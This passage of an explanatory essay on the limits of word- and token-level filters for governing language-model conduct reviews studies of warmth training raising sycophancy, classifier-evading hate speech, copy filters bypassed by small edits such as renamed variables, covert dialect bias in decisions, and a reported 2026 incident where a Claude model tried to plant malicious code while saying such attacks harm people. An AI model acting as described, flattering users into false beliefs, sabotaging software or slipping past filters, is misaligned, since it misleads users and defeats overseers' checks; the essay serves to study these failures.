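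Training can produce a similar conflict. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) trained five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. To create the training data, GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 chatbot responses in 1,617 real conversations with more empathy and validation, under instructions to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy.

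Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some messages also contained a personal remark or a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| Added to the question | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
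| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotional remark | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract are presumably for the worst-affected combinations of model and task.

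Further training alone doesn't seem to cause the effect. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral), error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that warm and cold texts may differ in other ways too.

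A developer who checked only standard benchmarks and refusals could easily miss the problem caused by the new tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in the system prompt, the losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent, though one model's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points when users held false beliefs. They did not test a token filter, but one that favours validating words might have a similar effect, because in human writing such words often accompany agreement. Raising the logits of "you're right" makes agreement more likely whether or not the customer is right.

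Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training with human ratings, says it can result from taking helpfulness too far, since assuming that the user is right makes an answer look more helpful. An honest answer can still be warm. The shop's second reply, for example, is both true and polite. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

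### Hateful statements without hateful words

Words can also do harm without being rude. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with prompts designed to make about half the statements toxic and half harmless. 98.2 percent of the statements contained no slurs or other profanity, so a word-list filter would pass nearly all of them. Raters gave one statement, that an article about LGBTQ+ issues need not mention trans people, at least 4 on a scale where 5 means very offensive or abusive.

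Hartvigsen and colleagues also built a decoding method, ALICE, to find statements that hate-speech classifiers get wrong. It scores each candidate continuation by adding, with equal weight, the language model's log-probability and the log-probability that HateBERT, one such classifier, assigns to a chosen class. When the prompt is meant to elicit hateful text, ALICE favours continuations that HateBERT rates as harmless, so it also acts as a detoxifying filter.

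Filtering with ALICE partly worked. On 62 hateful prompts, the average human rating fell from 3.75 with ordinary sampling to 2.97 with ALICE, but raters still judged 40.3 percent of the filtered statements toxic, compared with 67.7 percent of the unfiltered ones. HateBERT misclassified 26.4 percent of statements generated with ALICE and 16.8 percent of those generated without it. That comparison includes harmless prompts, for which ALICE was used in the opposite direction, to make innocent statements look toxic.

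A filter guided by a classifier removes some hateful content but also selects for hateful content that the classifier can't recognise. Better training data reduces this problem. Hartvigsen and colleagues retrained HateBERT on their statements and tested it on three collections of human-written text. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on the first collection, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the second and from 0.47 to 0.66 on the third. The retrained classifier would still have ranked about three in ten such pairs wrongly.

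These results are from 2022. In a 2026 test, Wang and colleagues steered the internal values of Llama 3 8B away from toxicity, without filtering tokens. Some of their prompts came from ToxiGen and a collection of implicit hate speech. Two people rated 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. The average toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.240 to 0.184.

That difference is about three texts in 60, and the two raters disagreed on 13 percent of their toxicity ratings, so it is modest evidence of improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that implicit bias and subtler harmful output may persist undetected by their method.

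### A perfect filter against copying

People can disagree about whether a statement is hateful. It is easier to tell whether a model has copied a passage, so copying offers a clearer test of a rule about wording. Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a token-level filter designed to prevent this.

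MemFree stores every sequence of ten tokens that appears at least ten times in the training data. During generation, it checks whether the next token would complete one of these sequences. If so, it masks that token and the model generates another. The store is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports a match that isn't there. It takes up 1.6 gigabytes for a training collection of about 800 gigabytes.

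The filter blocks every stored sequence, and it made the output much less similar to the original when the model would otherwise have copied closely. Some outputs were still near copies in which the models had changed capitals or spacing, made small spelling mistakes or replaced "and" with "&". These changes get past the filter because it checks only for unbroken sequences. If a model copies a passage of 50 tokens but changes every tenth one, no run of ten tokens matches, although 90 percent of the passage is copied.

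Ippolito and colleagues found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot's filter, which in 2022 blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code by roughly 150 characters. Copilot stopped when the researchers asked for a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When they asked for it just as openly but gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote out the function with French names throughout.

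Researchers call filters against exact copying necessary but not sufficient. If a model reproduces a private letter with one comma changed, the output can pass the filter, but a person can still recognise the letter. A shop's ban on the phrase "you forgot" has the same weakness, because the model can still blame the customer in other words. These failures are harder to measure because blame has no original text to compare the output with.

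### Decisions that sound polite

A harmful output may be a single neutral word. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied such outputs in 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. They gave each model texts in African American English and in Standardized American English and asked about the person who wrote them, without mentioning race. In one pair, the texts begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

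The researchers then measured the probability of next words, much as a token filter would. After a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be", they compared the probabilities of words like "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two dialects. They also asked explicitly about African Americans. The table compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained further using human feedback (people's ratings of responses). The scores show how favourable the most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 to 2.

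| Question | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| About a speaker of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The answers to the open question became much more favourable. The small change in the second row could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. But it does show that what a model writes about a group can improve greatly while its associations with members of that group stay the same.

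These associations affected the models' decisions. Hofmann and colleagues presented hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1 percent when it was in Standardized American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with Standardized American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

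The trials were artificial, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures don't measure how current models behave. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice, so increasing size alone did not solve the problem.

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish representational harm, which comes from portraying a group badly, from allocational harm, which comes from distributing jobs, punishments or other outcomes unfairly. A tone filter can reduce representational harm by making "lazy" less likely, but it wouldn't act on "convicted", because that word is polite. Masking "convicted" would make the model treat both groups equally, but only because it would acquit everyone.

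The bias also appears only when someone compares many decisions about similar people, since each conviction might look defensible by itself. A token filter works on one text at a time, so even a very good classifier inside it couldn't make that comparison. The shop's model could word every refusal courteously and still have this problem if it offered refunds more readily to customers who write in standard English.

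### Whether training goes deeper than style

The most disputable part of the argument's second step is its mention of reasons, because it is unclear whether a language model has reasons in the sense that a person does. In practice, the point concerns what happens where a rule doesn't apply. A mask doesn't change the model's parameters, so an insult it has suppressed returns if someone switches the filter off.

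Alignment training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, does change the model's parameters, but some research suggests that this change is largely a matter of style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares models before and after alignment training.

1. The aligned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
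2. At each position, the researchers give the original model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point.
3. They record where the aligned model's next token stands in the original model's ranking.

Across 1,000 questions with Llama 2 7B, the aligned model's token was also the original model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions. In three pairs of original and aligned models, only 5 to 7 percent of tokens had clearly shifted, meaning they were not among the original model's top three choices. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "However", while tokens that carried facts usually hadn't shifted.

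Lin and colleagues then tried to get similar behaviour without further training. They gave the original models a system prompt and as few as three example answers in the style of an assistant. On their tests of helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety, the prompted models matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. They take these results as strong evidence that alignment training mainly teaches a model to adopt an assistant's style.

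If a few tokens account for most of the difference between a raw model and an assistant, a filter that changes those tokens could have a large effect. But the small number of tokens doesn't show that the difference is superficial, because some tokens matter much more than others. The tokens that differ include "cannot", "sorry" and others that begin refusals.

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary and the aligned model answers "I cannot help you with that." Perhaps only "cannot" has shifted, and the original model, given "I cannot", would have finished the sentence the same way. The two models would then agree on nearly every token, even though the original model on its own might have written "I can help you with that." The experiment always gives the original model the aligned model's text so far, so it counts as agreement every matching token after a refusal that the original model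 might not have made.

The shifts were largest near the start of an answer, where such decisions tend to occur. Earlier, a filter changed just one word, a tiny edit when counted in tokens, and turned a refusal to discuss Molotov cocktails into a description of how to make them.

The findings also cover chat answers from models released in 2023, so they provide little evidence about models that have since had extensive training in reasoning and in carrying out long tasks. In those tasks, much depends on the sequence of actions, and comparing wording might miss the important differences.

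### When a model acts against its own answer

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a July security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in simulated replays, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

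A filter that checked only those answers would have passed them. But an agent also acts by producing tokens, usually commands that other software carries out, so a decoder can restrict some actions directly. The shop could mask the name of its refund tool whenever it has no record of a payment, which would prevent the model from issuing a refund through that tool. This rule about conduct is easier to enforce than most rules about tone.

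Blocking a command has limited effect because the command to publish a software package may look the same whether the package is useful or malicious. An agent that can run its own programs also has many ways to send the same file, just as the models in the word-ban tests had many ways to spell "Hello World". Blocking one command works best when the agent has only a few tools and each does one well-defined thing.

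### Training on principles

Some developers try to train judgement that applies to wording and actions alike. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It contrasts using clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions, and a tone constraint addresses none of these causes.

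A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic wants models to understand why it asks for certain behaviour, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution directly in training, to create training examples and to rank responses. This changes the model itself, unlike putting a principle in a prompt or using the decoding method that amplifies one.

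In the shop's case, a model with good judgement would avoid blaming the customer, but it would also see that this norm is meant to treat customers decently, so it would not invent a server failure. If the customer's mistake had exposed their card details to a fraudster, it would tell them plainly, even if the sentence sounded like an accusation. No list of phrases could settle all these cases in advance.

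No one has yet proven that such training reliably produces this judgement. A model can learn to explain a principle well without acting on it, and the replays of the July incident show how far a model's actions can differ from its answers. Anthropic's own investigation of Claude's behaviour in such incidents found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found biased reasoning, as Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

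The incident came six months after Anthropic published the constitution, but it can't show that training on principles is useless, because a single model's failure can't reveal what the training prevented. The test conditions in AISI's *Incident Report* were also deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A fair evaluation would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on the principles and one not, on many tasks where a harmful action would help.

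Training can also spread habits that nobody intended, such as the mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models. A developer can search for a creature's name, but a slightly wrong idea of fairness is much harder to notice. Even the people who grade the model's decisions may disagree about the right answer.

### What narrow rules do well

Wording is part of conduct, because insulting someone is doing something to them. The argument from wording to conduct goes too far if it treats the two as separate. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite research that demeaning language about minority groups, even without slurs, is often psychologically damaging to their members and can reinforce prejudice. Their raters rated statements as about equally harmful whether they imagined a person or an AI system as the author. A filter that stops the shop's model from calling a customer stupid prevents a real wrong, whatever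 else the shop does.

Narrow rules are also easy to check. The shop can search every reply for a banned expression, and a customer or regulator can repeat the search and get the same result. A model's judgement can't be checked this way, since its next decision may differ from the last for reasons that are hard to reconstruct. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, because its constitution keeps some hard constraints alongside its broader principles. One of these is a ban on helping with biological weapons, which is still far too complex for a word list to enforce.

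A filter that estimates how a text will continue can enforce more than tone. In the formula for the ideal next token, the acceptable outcome can be defined by any property that someone can judge. The shop could require replies to be both true and free of blame. In the mistyped card number example, an exact filter for this requirement would leave only "The card number doesn't match. Could you check it?"

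The judge would need access to the payment record. Suppose it checks for blame perfectly but misses half of the false replies. The true reply would then pass with a weight of 0.15 and the false one with a weight of 0.075, half its original weight. A third of the replies that pass would still be false, compared with half under the tone filter and 15 percent in the unfiltered model.

The shop could train the estimate on what happened after each reply, such as whether the customer managed to pay within a day. The filter would then favour useful explanations over pleasant ones, and it could score an invented server failure low because that reply leaves customers with the same faulty card number. But it would also favour "Your order will be cancelled in ten minutes" if that sentence got more people to pay, even if the shop had no plan to cancel anything.
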